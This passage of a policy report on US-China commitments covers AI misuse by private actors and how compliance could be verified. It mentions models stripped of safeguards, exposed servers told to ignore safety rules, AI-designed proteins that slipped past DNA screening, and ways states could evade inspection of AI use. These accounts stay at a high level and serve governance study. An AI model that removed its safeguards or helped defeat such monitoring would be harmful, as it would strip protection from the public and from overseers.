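China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, has suggested that the two countries already share such a duty. Two days after the Washington summit in September 2026, official media quoted him as saying that Trump and Xi had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (The New Indian Express, *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*, 2026). Neither government's list of results includes such a duty.

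American officials wanted narrower cooperation on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI. They also suggested asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. That could work for closed models, but developers of open-weight models cannot trace misuse to its source, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out, so they would have little to share.

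### What due diligence requires

The legal rule on harm by private people comes from a case about a minefield, the International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949). On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 45 sailors died. Britain took Albania to court. The judges found no proof that Albania had laid the mines or asked Yugoslavia to do it, but they held Albania responsible, by 11 votes to 5, because it had known about the mines and warned nobody. They inferred that Albania knew because lookouts on the coast could watch the channel, the nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and the work must have taken at least two hours.

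The court held that no state may "allow knowingly its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights" of others (IILJ, *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania*, 2016). The victim may rely on circumstantial evidence, because a government controls what outsiders can find out inside its borders. But the court also ruled against Britain, whose navy had swept the strait for mines without Albania's consent, partly to secure them as evidence. The judgment therefore doesn't support a government that breaks into a foreign server after tracing an attack to it.

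In 2015 the UN group of government experts that wrote the norm on critical infrastructure also adapted the Corfu rule to computers. It wrote that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts" by cyber means. UNIDIR's *Due Diligence in Cyberspace* (2023) traces this norm to the due diligence principle. The norm is voluntary, like the ten adopted with it. The UN OEWG, a working group open to all member states, reaffirmed all eleven in the final report of its 2021–2025 session. Nobody checks whether governments follow them. According to UNIDIR (2026), an earlier working group recommended only that states survey their own efforts.

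A United Nations expert report of 2021 explains what a government should do under the norm:

1. The victim's government notifies the government whose territory the attack comes from or passes through.
2. The notified government acknowledges the message, which does not mean that it accepts the accusation.
3. It takes feasible and proportionate steps to investigate the activity and end it.
4. If it cannot do this alone, it may ask other states or private companies for help.

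Under the report, governments are not expected to monitor everything on their networks, and an attack from a country's territory does not by itself make that country responsible.

The norm refers to "internationally wrongful acts", which only states can commit, so a government could argue that it does not cover a criminal gang's attack. The *Tallinn Manual*, an unofficial guide to the law of cyber operations, does cover private attacks with serious consequences, according to CCDCOE's page *Due diligence*. American and Chinese drafters could avoid the argument by writing "cyber operations that cause serious harm" instead.

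#### What Washington and Beijing have said

The United States and China both expect a state to act once it knows that harmful activity is coming from its territory. In 2021 the United States said it had not found enough evidence that due diligence was a general legal obligation, but it believed that a state notified of such activity "must take reasonable steps" against it. China said the same year that no state shall knowingly allow its territory, or facilities its government controls, to be used for cyber activities that undermine other states' security or interests.

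There is disagreement about what harm should trigger a state's duty to address misuse by private users. If the duty covers harm to another state's "interests", it could extend to a website in California that criticises the Communist Party, and no American government could promise to shut such a site down. A closed list of harms, such as interrupted hospital care, would avoid that dispute.

The other difficulty is establishing what a government knew. Albania's lookouts could hardly have missed ships laying mines for two hours, but a government may know nothing about one customer of a data centre. Austria and Norway extend the duty to attacks that a government should have known about, and Norway adds that this standard is easier to meet when the attackers use familiar malware. The United States and China have not gone that far. A rule based on actual knowledge rewards a government for not looking,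 as the word "knowingly" did in the 2015 pledge. Formal notice is the simplest remedy, because a government that has acknowledged a warning can no longer say it was unaware.

The American view that the duty is not binding also puts the United States at a disadvantage. Switzerland and Denmark say that the victim of a breach may take countermeasures, but a government that denies the duty is binding cannot claim that right.

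### Duties under the weapons treaties and Resolution 1540

Governments have stronger duties when private people try to make weapons of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention requires each member to prohibit and prevent the making of biological weapons anywhere under its control. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to criminalize violations by anyone on its territory and by its citizens abroad. Both countries have such laws. Making a biological weapon can bring a life sentence in the United States, and China's Criminal Law punishes people who illegally make, trade or transport dangerous pathogens. Both offences apply whether or not the offender used AI.

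In April 2004, a few months after the exposure of a smuggling network run by the Pakistani nuclear engineer A. Q. Khan, the UN Security Council extended these duties to every country. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* (2004) is binding. It requires all states to:

- give no support to non-state actors who try to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- adopt and enforce laws that forbid such people to make, hold or use these weapons, to attempt it, or to assist or finance it;
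- control the materials involved, through secure storage, border checks and export licences.

The resolution does not mention AI, but some of its terms could cover it. The controls apply to "related materials", which include technology on a treaty's list or a government's own control list. A government could list a model trained for dangerous biological work and require a licence to export it. It would have to list the model before release, because export rules such as America's generally exempt technology that anyone can already download. A developer who publishes a general-purpose model for ordinary use is not assisting a weapon-maker in the resolution's sense.

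Chatham House expected the resolution's main effect to be on non-state actors, provided that states carried it out. The record is mixed.

| What the committee overseeing the resolution counts | Figure |
|---|---|
| States that have sent a first report, due in October 2004 | 185 of 193 |
| States with a named contact person | 157 |
| States that have sent a voluntary action plan | 39 |
| Requests for help, October 2024 to October 2025 | 5 |
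| States offering help | 46 |
| Experts in post, March 2026 | 6 of 9 |

Most of these figures come from a statement by the chair of the 1540 Committee (2025), and those on contacts and experts come from Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). A first report can describe very weak laws, so a better measure is the share of possible controls that states have on record. In 2022 that share was 61 per cent for nuclear weapons and 58 per cent for chemical weapons, but only 50 per cent for biological weapons, the field where AI may help private users most, according to BWC ISU (2022), the office that supports the biological treaty.

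Politics also slows the committee. It had no chair in March 2026 because Council members had not finished allocating the posts. Proposals from its experts go ahead only if no member objects. The United States wants looser supervision of the experts, while Russia wants the committee to direct them strictly. In November 2025 the American delegate complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts from attending regional meetings. The committee's chair called full implementation "a long-term task", according to the United Nations' *9973rd Meeting (AM)*.

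The committee must review the resolution by December 2027, which gives Washington and Beijing a chance to propose new guidance. The UAE Mission to the UN has already warned the Council that non-state actors could use AI to develop weapons of mass destruction. The committee recently published its first voluntary technical guide, on export controls, and UNODA (2026) calls the guide a key milestone. The two governments could propose a second guide, on screening orders for synthetic DNA. This would not require a new legal duty, although Russia or any other member could block it.

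### What people have done with openly available models

The public record of AI misuse is biased towards closed models, because their developers can monitor how customers use them. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Anthropic found and banned the accounts. If the criminal had run an open-weight model on their own computer, there would have been no account to find, and investigators might never have learned that AI was involved.

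The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites analyses that found numerous open-weight models altered to perform harmful tasks or disable safeguards. Such alterations are better evidence of intent than of damage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users will lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, but highly motivated users are a concern. It adds that attackers may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

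#### Cybercrime

The best-documented attack with an open model came from a state. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malicious software that used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder to generate commands to run on infected machines. The team attributed the software, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military intelligence group. The attackers used Qwen through Hugging Face's online service instead of downloading it, so Hugging Face could have cut them off had it noticed.

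A month later the security firm ESET announced what it believed was the first AI-powered ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It was a prototype that researchers at New York University had built to test whether a model could manage a whole attack, and it ran on a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The researchers estimated that one run would cost about $0.70 with a commercial model, a charge that an open model would avoid. The prototype showed that such attacks are feasible, but it was not used against any victim.

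In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported that over 293 days they had found about 175,000 computers, in 130 countries, offering open models to anyone on the internet. Most were exposed because their owners had set them up carelessly. At least 201 used standard instructions telling the model to ignore safety rules. That is a small share, but the researchers could see only how the computers were set up, not what people asked the models to do. A criminal could use any of these computers, and the police might then question the owner instead.

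#### Biology

No biological attack is publicly known to have involved an AI model, so the evidence comes from experiments. The research group Active Site published the largest in February 2026. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for eight weeks on tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the internet-only group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better on most of the individual tasks, and a further analysis estimated its overall performance at 1.4 times that of the internet-only group, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could not rule out a substantial benefit from AI.

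A 2026 study by Scale AI, a data company, and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, had more worrying results. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without them. Together with the laboratory trial, the study suggests that models pass on knowledge well and that manual skill was still an obstacle in 2025. Both studies tested closed models. If open models trail closed ones by several months, people can now download models at least as capable as those in the laboratory trial. Nobody has published a trial of that size with the newest models.

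Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. That version did worse than OpenAI's own closed model o3, and in biology it did only slightly better than open models already available. OpenAI took this as a reason to publish. The comparison is fair for one release, but each developer can justify a slightly more dangerous model by comparing it with the previous release, and over many releases these small increases add up.

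### Control points that survive publication

A model produces text and code. To do serious harm with them, a private user still has to obtain materials or gain access to a system or facility, and other people control many of these steps.

| Control point | American law | Chinese law |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic DNA | Screening rules tied to federal research money, which Trump ordered agencies to rewrite in May 2025; no general duty on sellers as of early 2026 | 2021 Biosecurity Law: buyers of listed equipment and agents must register, and individuals may not buy them; no express duty to screen every DNA order |
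| Rented computing | A 2024 proposal to make cloud companies identify foreign customers was still not final in early 2026 | 2022 law against online fraud: customers for servers and cloud services must give their real identity |
| Sites that host models | No general duty to inspect uploads; knowingly helping a crime is itself a crime | 2023 rules: public AI services must act against illegal use; developers who offer no service to the public in China are exempt |
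| Payment | Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges must identify customers and report suspicious transfers; paying a sanctioned gang is illegal | Banks must identify customers; cryptocurrency businesses have been illegal since 2021 |
| Policing | Hacking is a federal crime | Hacking and supplying tools for it are crimes |
| Defence of targets | Binding security standards for the main power grid, few for water companies | 2021 rules bind operators of critical information systems |

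**DNA synthesis** is the most useful control point in biology. Few laboratories make long stretches of DNA themselves, and sellers can screen each order for known dangerous sequences. AI can help people evade this screening. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that they had used openly available tools to design altered versions of 72 harmful proteins, on a computer only, and that screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. Screening can therefore keep up if somebody maintains the software, but it does little good while customers can buy from sellers who do not screen. A bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in early 2026 would make screening compulsory in the United States.

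Cloud companies can stop a different group of people, those who rent hardware to misuse the largest open models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* expects misuse of these models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because the models need so much hardware and expertise. Many of these actors would have to rent the hardware, and a cloud company that knows its customers can help the police find them. This control has no effect on smaller models, which can run on a home computer. China's identity rule is stricter than anything in American law, but the identity records also help the Chinese government watch its critics, and American companies and civil-liberties groups would oppose copying the rule.

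A hosting site cannot recall copies that users have already downloaded, but it can refuse to distribute versions built for fraud or hacking. This makes misuse harder for unskilled criminals, who are most likely to depend on ready-made tools. Many of the models in question are released by posting their weights on an American site. Chinese law does not clearly cover a laboratory that does this, and American law does not require the site to check the weights.

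Ransomware gangs also need to get paid. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, estimated that victims paid about $814 million in 2024, down from $1.25 billion in 2023. It attributed the drop to police operations and victims' refusal to pay. The estimate covers only payments Chainalysis could trace, and its estimates tend to rise as it finds more. Still, payments fell in a year when open models improved greatly.

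Police investigating cross-border misuse usually need evidence from another country. The United States and China signed an agreement on legal assistance in 2000 but have no extradition treaty, so a suspect who stays at home is safe from prosecution unless the home government brings a case. A UN convention on cybercrime obliges members to preserve and share electronic evidence. China signed it after it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. American human-rights groups fear that governments will use the convention to pursue critics abroad.

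Protecting the targets is the only measure that works without knowing who the attacker is or which model they used. It also helps against attacks by states. A government that is serious about private misuse would therefore put much of its effort into protecting its own hospitals and water companies, which it can do without an international agreement.

### Whether a licence can restrict use

Developers have tried to control how their models are used through the licence that comes with the weights. Meta's policy for its Llama models prohibited their use for military purposes, warfare and espionage. In November 2024 Reuters reported that six Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had built a tool called ChatBIT on an early Llama model. Their paper described it as suitable for military dialogue and questions. It was trained on only about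 100,000 military conversations, and Reuters could not establish that any unit was using it.

Meta said the use was unauthorised and broke its policy. It added that a single outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing so much in its own. The company had few other options. It could have sued for breach of contract, but a Chinese court was very unlikely to rule against the army, and an American judgment would not have removed the model from computers in China. Meta learned of the project because the researchers published their work, and criminals would not do that.

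Days after the report, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama for national security, so its ban on military use now depended on the user's country. Several Chinese developers have dropped use restrictions altogether. DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025 under a standard licence that allows almost anything, and Moonshot's main condition for its K2 model was that very large businesses display the model's name.

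Licences can still influence companies that employ lawyers and care about their reputations, and a government can increase that influence by requiring its own contractors to comply with them. Licences do little to restrain armies and criminals, so a government should not count a developer's licence as a reasonable step towards preventing misuse.

### The fentanyl precedent

China has accepted a duty to police private suppliers before, in the case of fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that has killed hundreds of thousands of Americans. In May 2019 China put all fentanyl-type drugs under control as a class, and direct shipments to the United States fell sharply. Chinese companies then sold precursors, the chemicals used to make fentanyl, to Mexican cartels, which made the drug themselves.

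China suspended cooperation on drugs in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the US House speaker. Biden and Xi restored it at Woodside in November 2023. A joint working group met from January 2024, and that September China began controlling three more precursors. Trump imposed tariffs over fentanyl in early 2025. He halved them that November after another agreement with Xi, under which China began requiring licences to export 13 chemicals to North America. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the law Trump had relied on did not authorise tariffs.

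American deaths from synthetic opioids fell from about 76,000 in 2023 to 48,000 in 2024. The fall began before the tariffs, so they cannot have caused it. Peter Reuter, Jonathan Caulkins and other drug-policy researchers argued in *Science* in January 2026 that the supply of fentanyl had shrunk, possibly because China had acted against precursor sellers. Wider use of an overdose antidote and fewer users may also explain part of the fall. As with Chinese hacking after 2014, outsiders can see an improvement but cannot tell how much of it the agreement caused.

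Fentanyl cooperation gives AI negotiators a workable template for regulating suppliers of physical goods and services. A government can license DNA sellers and inspect cloud companies much as it does chemical exporters. This approach suits developers of published models poorly, because a gang needs to download a model only once, whereas a cartel has to keep buying precursors.

Chemical sellers responded to each list of controlled chemicals by switching to ones not on it, so a duty to regulate suppliers should cover a class of service and leave the details to an annex. China was also able to suspend drug cooperation because of a dispute over Taiwan, since nothing kept the drug talks separate from other disputes. A clause on private misuse could say that neither government will let an unrelated dispute stop it from assisting in cases that threaten lives. A government could still break that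 promise, but it would have to do so openly.

### One attack, three countries

Suppose a developer in state A publishes a capable model. A year later, a gang in state C removes the model's safeguards, rents servers from a company in A, and locks the computers of several hospitals in state B. A and B could be China and the United States, in either order.

| Stage | What A owes under existing texts | What they leave out |
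|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | Laws against hacking; an effort to prevent the spread of malicious cyber tools | Any duty to test a general-purpose model before its release |
| During the attack | After notice from B: acknowledge it, investigate and stop what the rented servers are doing | Any duty to stop what the model does on computers in C |
| After the attack | Reasonable help in establishing the facts | Compensation, if A broke no binding duty |

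The 2015 norms ask states to "seek to prevent the proliferation of malicious ICT tools". A model trained to break into computer systems fits this description, but one that writes all kinds of software probably doesn't. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a broader duty in human-rights law. It argues that a state must address threats to life that arise on its territory, even if the victims live elsewhere, and that AI development can be such a threat. On that view, the state where the model was developed should have looked into its dangers before release. Neither government is likely to accept this, because the United States has long denied that the main human-rights treaty it has joined applies abroad, and China has never ratified that treaty.

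The answer would be different if the gang were trying to make a pathogen. The Biological Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540 would then have bound A from the start to outlaw the attempt and control the materials. If a company in A had sold the gang DNA without checking the order, B could fairly ask whether A's controls were "appropriate" and "effective", the words the resolution uses.

During the attack, the due diligence norm applies to A because of the rented servers. Once B has sent evidence, A should get the server company to cut the gang off and keep its records. Because hospitals are critical infrastructure, A should also respond to B's requests for help under a separate norm, for example by having the developer explain how the altered model behaves. The norm does not require A to guarantee a result. If the gang had used only its own computers in C, B could ask A for little beyond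 this help.

C has the greatest duty to act, since the gang is on its territory. Austria's government describes a nearly identical case, in which a state rejects a warning about hackers on its territory and refuses to investigate. Austria concludes that the state has broken its duty. If C wants to act but lacks skilled investigators, A and B can offer some. If C protects the gang, A and B can press it together, which should work better than either pressing it alone.

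Albania had to pay because it knew about the mines and gave no warning. If state A acted promptly on state B's notice, it would owe nothing, and the hospitals would bear the loss unless their insurers covered it. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) argues that research on responsible AI has concentrated on preventing harm and neglected compensation, especially for harm that crosses borders. Tran outlines a global compensation scheme but acknowledges that rivalry between the leading AI powers is an obstacle. Even when a court orders payment, it can take a long time to arrive. Britain and Albania, for example, settled the Corfu claim only in 1992.

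#### A clause for the two governments

The United States and China could close some of these gaps between themselves with the following text:

1. Each government will require companies on its territory to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and to identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power.
2. When one government sends evidence that people or servers on the other's territory are taking part in a serious attack on hospitals, electricity, water or payments, or in an attempt to make a biological or chemical weapon, the other will acknowledge it within 24 hours.
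3. The notified government will take reasonable steps to stop the activity and will preserve the evidence. From that moment it may not claim that it did not know.
4. Within 90 days it will prosecute the people responsible if they are within its reach, or explain in writing why it has not.
5. If the attackers are in a third country, both governments will ask that country to act and will offer to help.
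6. A government is not responsible for an attack merely because a developer on its territory published the model.

Notice under paragraph 2 could go through the planned channel for AI incidents.

Paragraph 6 will attract the most criticism, because under it a country that gains from publishing a model does not answer for the harm the model does elsewhere. But China, which publishes most of the leading open models, would not sign without it, and American developers publish models too. Governments that want to restrain publication need a rule that requires developers to pass tests before they release a model.

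Paragraph 4 could embarrass either side, since both countries' intelligence services have worked with private hackers whom they would not want to see in court. If the two sides cannot accept it, the negotiators should still keep paragraphs 2 and 3. These require little more than what both governments said in 2021 that states should do, and they remove the excuse that has been most useful to governments that tolerate hackers.

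## How to check whether a state keeps its commitment

If Washington and Beijing adopted clauses on nuclear decisions, civilian infrastructure and private users, each would want evidence that the other was keeping them. Verification means gathering and judging that evidence, and it can be useful without being perfect. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) quotes the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, who wanted to detect any militarily significant breach "in time to respond effectively". A government would meet that standard if it found intruders in its power grid early enough to lock them out before they switched anything off, but not if it learned of an automated launch system only when the system launched missiles.

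### Why use is harder to see than a silo or a training run

A missile silo takes months to build and stays in one place, so satellites can photograph it repeatedly. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips running for months. But a forbidden use of a finished model may take minutes, inside a secret building, on chips that do permitted work before and after.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, give four reasons why rules on using models are generally harder to check than rules on developing them:

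- People use models in many places and on many kinds of equipment.
- Inspectors would have to see far more private and secret material.
- A small amount of use can be enough to help make a weapon, so inspectors would have to examine a large share of it.
- Most methods of proving that a particular model produced a particular answer take many times longer than producing the answer.

Even a complete transcript may not show whether a use was forbidden. Harack and colleagues point out that the same request can be acceptable from a security tester and misuse from a criminal, so an inspector would have to know who made the request.

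Promises of restraint are also harder to verify, because a government can prove that it did something with one good piece of evidence but must account for everything it did to prove that it never did something. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious work, including installing monitoring hardware and building a data centre that both sides trust. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect verification to improve only from "very limited" to "limited".

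### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | How a government could evade it | What it could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Secret plans, orders and systems | Tell few people and keep the work off networks | A single forbidden use, with luck |
| Investigation of an attack | Who did it, though often not whether AI helped | Use contractors, common tools or false clues | A single forbidden use, if the victim notices it |
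| Declared procedures | What the rules require | Issue secret orders | Nothing by themselves |
| Observed exercises | How crews behave when someone is watching | Stage a show | A forbidden habit, if the crew slips |
| Sealed decision records | Whether a person gave a particular command | Use an unregistered weapon | A single forbidden use of a registered weapon |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What insiders know | Use a small, loyal team | A large programme, or a single use if someone talks |
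| Checks on data-centre chips | Whether the chips do only declared work | Run the model elsewhere, or declare the work as something harmless | Mostly large-scale development or deployment |

#### Evidence a government can gather by itself

Intelligence agencies can check compliance without the other side's permission, but they can miss even large systems, and outsiders rarely learn what they know. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system went into service in 1985, but the public learned of it only in 1993, when the American researcher Bruce Blair described it. If American intelligence knew earlier, it did not say so publicly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that third countries also find it hard to judge secret evidence that one government holds against another.

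Attacks on infrastructure leave evidence in the victim's own computers, which the victim can search without anyone's permission. The search can still take a long time. In February 2024, American agencies reported that Chinese hackers had kept access to some victims' systems for at least five years. Attackers can also plant false clues. The hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea made their software resemble North Korea's, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

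A commitment to regulate private companies is the easiest to test, because anyone can pose as a customer. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 DNA sellers and that 36 had sent them. If the United States and China promised to make DNA sellers screen orders, each could allow the other to place similar test orders.

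#### Procedures, exercises and insiders

A government can give the other side its written rules, such as those on who may order a launch and how long officers must spend checking a warning. The rules don't prove that anyone follows them, but they give an officer grounds to object to a contrary order and let the other government compare them with later leaks.

Exercises come closer to real behaviour. Under a 1986 agreement, the United States, the Soviet Union and most European countries invited one another's officers to watch their larger exercises. American and Chinese officers could likewise watch each other's crews respond to a mock missile warning, in which the duty officer has to find a second source before confirming the attack. But the host would choose a good crew and could use different software on ordinary days. Exercises that a state doesn't expect foreigners to see are better evidence,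 but records of them may not become available for decades, as happened with the Warsaw Pact's.

Insiders are most useful for detecting a breach that needs many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, any of whom might have talked. They suggest that inspectors meet employees regularly in person, accept anonymous reports and offer rewards. They also warn that a violator could use a small, closely watched team, and that AI may reduce the number of people needed. Using a finished model already takes very few people. Rewiring a launch system would take more, but telling a foreign government about it would be espionage, which can carry the death penalty in both countries, and neither government is likely to let the other's officials interview its missile crews.

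### Records for autonomous weapons

A ban on weapons that choose their own targets seems impossible to check if the same drone can fly with or without human approval. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, accept that nobody can verify that a weapon's software lacks an autonomous mode, because switching to it may be as simple as changing a setting. The paper, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who favour a ban, proposes checking each attack afterwards:

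1. The control console records the video and data shown to the operator, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands and the identity codes of the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A device whose design both sides know, which the authors call a "glass box", turns the record of the moments before the attack into a short code called a hash, and adds the time.
3. The government keeps the record. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the hashes, which reveal nothing about the attack.
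4. A second glass box on the weapon stores the same hash and the time of firing. The command must have come before the shot.
5. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks for the record and computes its hash again. If the government has altered anything, the two hashes will differ.

A hash works like a seal, making any change to a text detectable. In Mittelsteadt's example, a common hash function reduces the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis to 64 characters. Changing even one letter would produce a completely different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the text from the 64 characters.

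The seal proves that nobody changed the record later, but an operator who approved whatever the machine suggested, without exercising any judgement, would also leave a valid record. The recorded times would help expose this, because hurried approvals would be only seconds apart. The scheme also misses weapons that a government never registered. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann rely on routine inspections and national intelligence to find those weapons. They expect these methods to reveal any activity large enough to threaten another country's security. That is plausible for a fleet that needs years of testing, but less so for a software update to drones already in service.

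#### Opening one part of a weapon

Mittelsteadt proposes that inspectors look inside only part of a weapon. A drone, for example, has separate subsystems for navigation, fuel, communications and firing. The owner would keep most of them closed, and inspectors would assume that these "quarantine zones" contain AI. The firing subsystem would be an open "verification zone", where inspectors would read the code and trace where its instructions come from. A simple program between the zones, called a checkpoint, could let a closed navigation system send coordinates but block any command to fire. The drone would pass inspection if the firing command could come only from a human-controlled source.

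The owner could change the software after the inspectors leave, so Mittelsteadt suggests that inspectors store a hash of the approved code and check the installed code against it on their next visit. Between visits, a sensor could monitor the faint electromagnetic signals that running electronics emit, known as Van Eck radiation, for signs of different code. Inspectors could also look for specialised AI chips near the firing system, though a small drone can run AI on an ordinary processor.

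Most existing weapons do not have such neatly separated parts, so armed forces would have to redesign them. Harack and colleagues add that a state could evade the inspection by having an automated system elsewhere send the command to fire. Inspectors would find that the drone takes commands only from its ground station, but they would also have to check whether a person was operating the station. A remotely controlled drone needs a working radio or cable link, so this evasion would somewhat reduce the attacker's range and resistance to jamming.

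### What checks on data-centre chips can show

Most recent research on AI verification deals with large data centres. Baker and colleagues ask how a state could check another's use of thousands of advanced chips over several months. Inspectors would have to establish that:

- the other side has described its declared work accurately;
- that work follows the rules;
- its known data centres do no undeclared work;
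- it has no hidden ones.

A government that wanted to cheat would choose whichever of these checks was easiest to evade, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check. For example, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recounts that earlier international safeguards concentrated on declared nuclear sites and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, each meant to cover all four points:

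1. Security features built into AI chips, which record what the chips do.
2. Taps on the network cables between chips.
3. Sensors that measure signals such as power use, combined with rerunning samples of the declared work.
4. Whistleblower programmes.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. National intelligence.

The last three could start soon, although nobody knows how reliable they would be. The first three need much more research and could require millions of new devices. Baker and colleagues think that only built-in chip features and network taps might also verify small-scale use of an advanced model, because these could confirm that every copy stays on monitored chips. Once a model's weights are public, its copies are no longer confined to those chips.

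Physical inspection needs less new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as usable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous.

#### Checking a sample of requests

Harack and colleagues describe how inspectors might check the use of models in a data centre without reading everything. The operator's computers would produce a hash of every request and answer, and the operator would submit these hashes to the inspectors. The inspectors would then choose some exchanges at random, and the operator would have to supply the originals to a jointly controlled data centre, which would test them and release only the result. Since the operator would not know in advance which exchanges would be chosen, it could not rewrite the ones that revealed a violation after submitting their hashes.

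Inspecting a random sample of requests works well for rules that take many requests to break. If inspectors examine 1 per cent of requests and planning a forbidden cyberattack takes 50, they have about a 40 per cent chance of drawing at least one of the 50. If the attack takes a single request, the chance is 1 per cent. Inspectors would also have to recognise the request as part of an attack, even though a defender might have typed the same words.

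#### Reading a chip's power supply

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), published on 24 November, reports the newest experiment. Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded its electric current for 23.4 hours. A program learned what the current looked like when the chip was idle or answering requests, the two activities the chip's operator had declared, and then raised an alarm at anything different.

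Although the program was given no examples of training, it detected all 188 bursts of training that Kimpson had hidden among the declared requests, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That rate is very good for one chip, but at a site with 10,000 chips it would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, unless inspectors ignored alarms from only a few chips.

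An operator can defeat the method by cheating while inspectors record the permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 short samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the alarm level, the program stopped detecting one kind of disguised training altogether and gave no warning that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the first recordings and later test the alarm with training they ran themselves. Kimpson used a small model and did not test the detector against an operator who adapted to it.

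The main limitation for checking a promise about use is that an alarm shows only that the chip did undeclared work, which may be harmless. The absence of an alarm is no more informative about forbidden use, because planning an attack is the same kind of work for the chip as planning a holiday. If the operator had declared that the chip answers requests, the current would probably look normal during either task.

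*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) has the same limit. It proposes hashing and time-stamping all the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, so that the operator can later show that declared work accounts for all of it. It leaves to others the problem of deciding whether the declared work was allowed.

These methods could support an agreement on training or on running a model for millions of users. They could also help check a few commitments on uses that need a great deal of computing, such as a ban on automated AI research above a certain size. A government could learn almost nothing from them about whether its rival had used a model in a missile-warning centre.

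### Copies too small to find

Even perfect monitoring of known data centres would miss models running elsewhere. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) work out the smallest computing site that outsiders can detect, measured in Nvidia H100 chips.

| Size of site | What an outsider could notice |
|---|---|
| 10,000 chips, about 10 megawatts | Large cooling towers or chillers, unusual for a building of that size |
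| 1,000 chips | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 chips | Almost nothing: the site fits in a 12-metre container |

Koopmanschap and Barten report that one program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity bills help little with the smallest sites, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as 100 chips. Tracing sales is more promising. Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest. They still think that roughly a million chips might remain unaccounted for, and they do not rule out that a government actively hiding a site could conceal one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

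Running a published model takes far fewer chips. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 35 of them could store the 2.8 terabytes of Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, and somewhat more could run it. The chips needed would therefore fit in the container. Smaller models run on a home computer, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis. An army that wanted to use a published model for a forbidden purpose could keep a copy on a few machines at a base.

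### Why inspection conflicts with military secrecy

A government could in principle invite inspectors to a military base, but they would learn military secrets. An inspector who watched officers confirm a missile warning would learn which sensors they trust and how many minutes they need, both of which an attacker would want to know. An inspector who read a cyber unit's requests to a model would learn which software flaws the unit was exploiting, and could have those flaws fixed at home.

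AI may worsen the conflict between inspection and secrecy. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that better analytical tools help inspectors detect breaches but also help them infer secrets from whatever else they see. If the host responds by showing less, more doubt remains, which opponents of the agreement can use to demand further access.

The main proposals limit how much a state must reveal when it is checked. Mittelsteadt's zones limit what inspectors see. The jointly controlled data centre described by Harack and colleagues would release only a result, such as pass or fail. Each government would have to believe that the other, which has some of the world's best hackers, had not tampered with the building, the chips or the tests.

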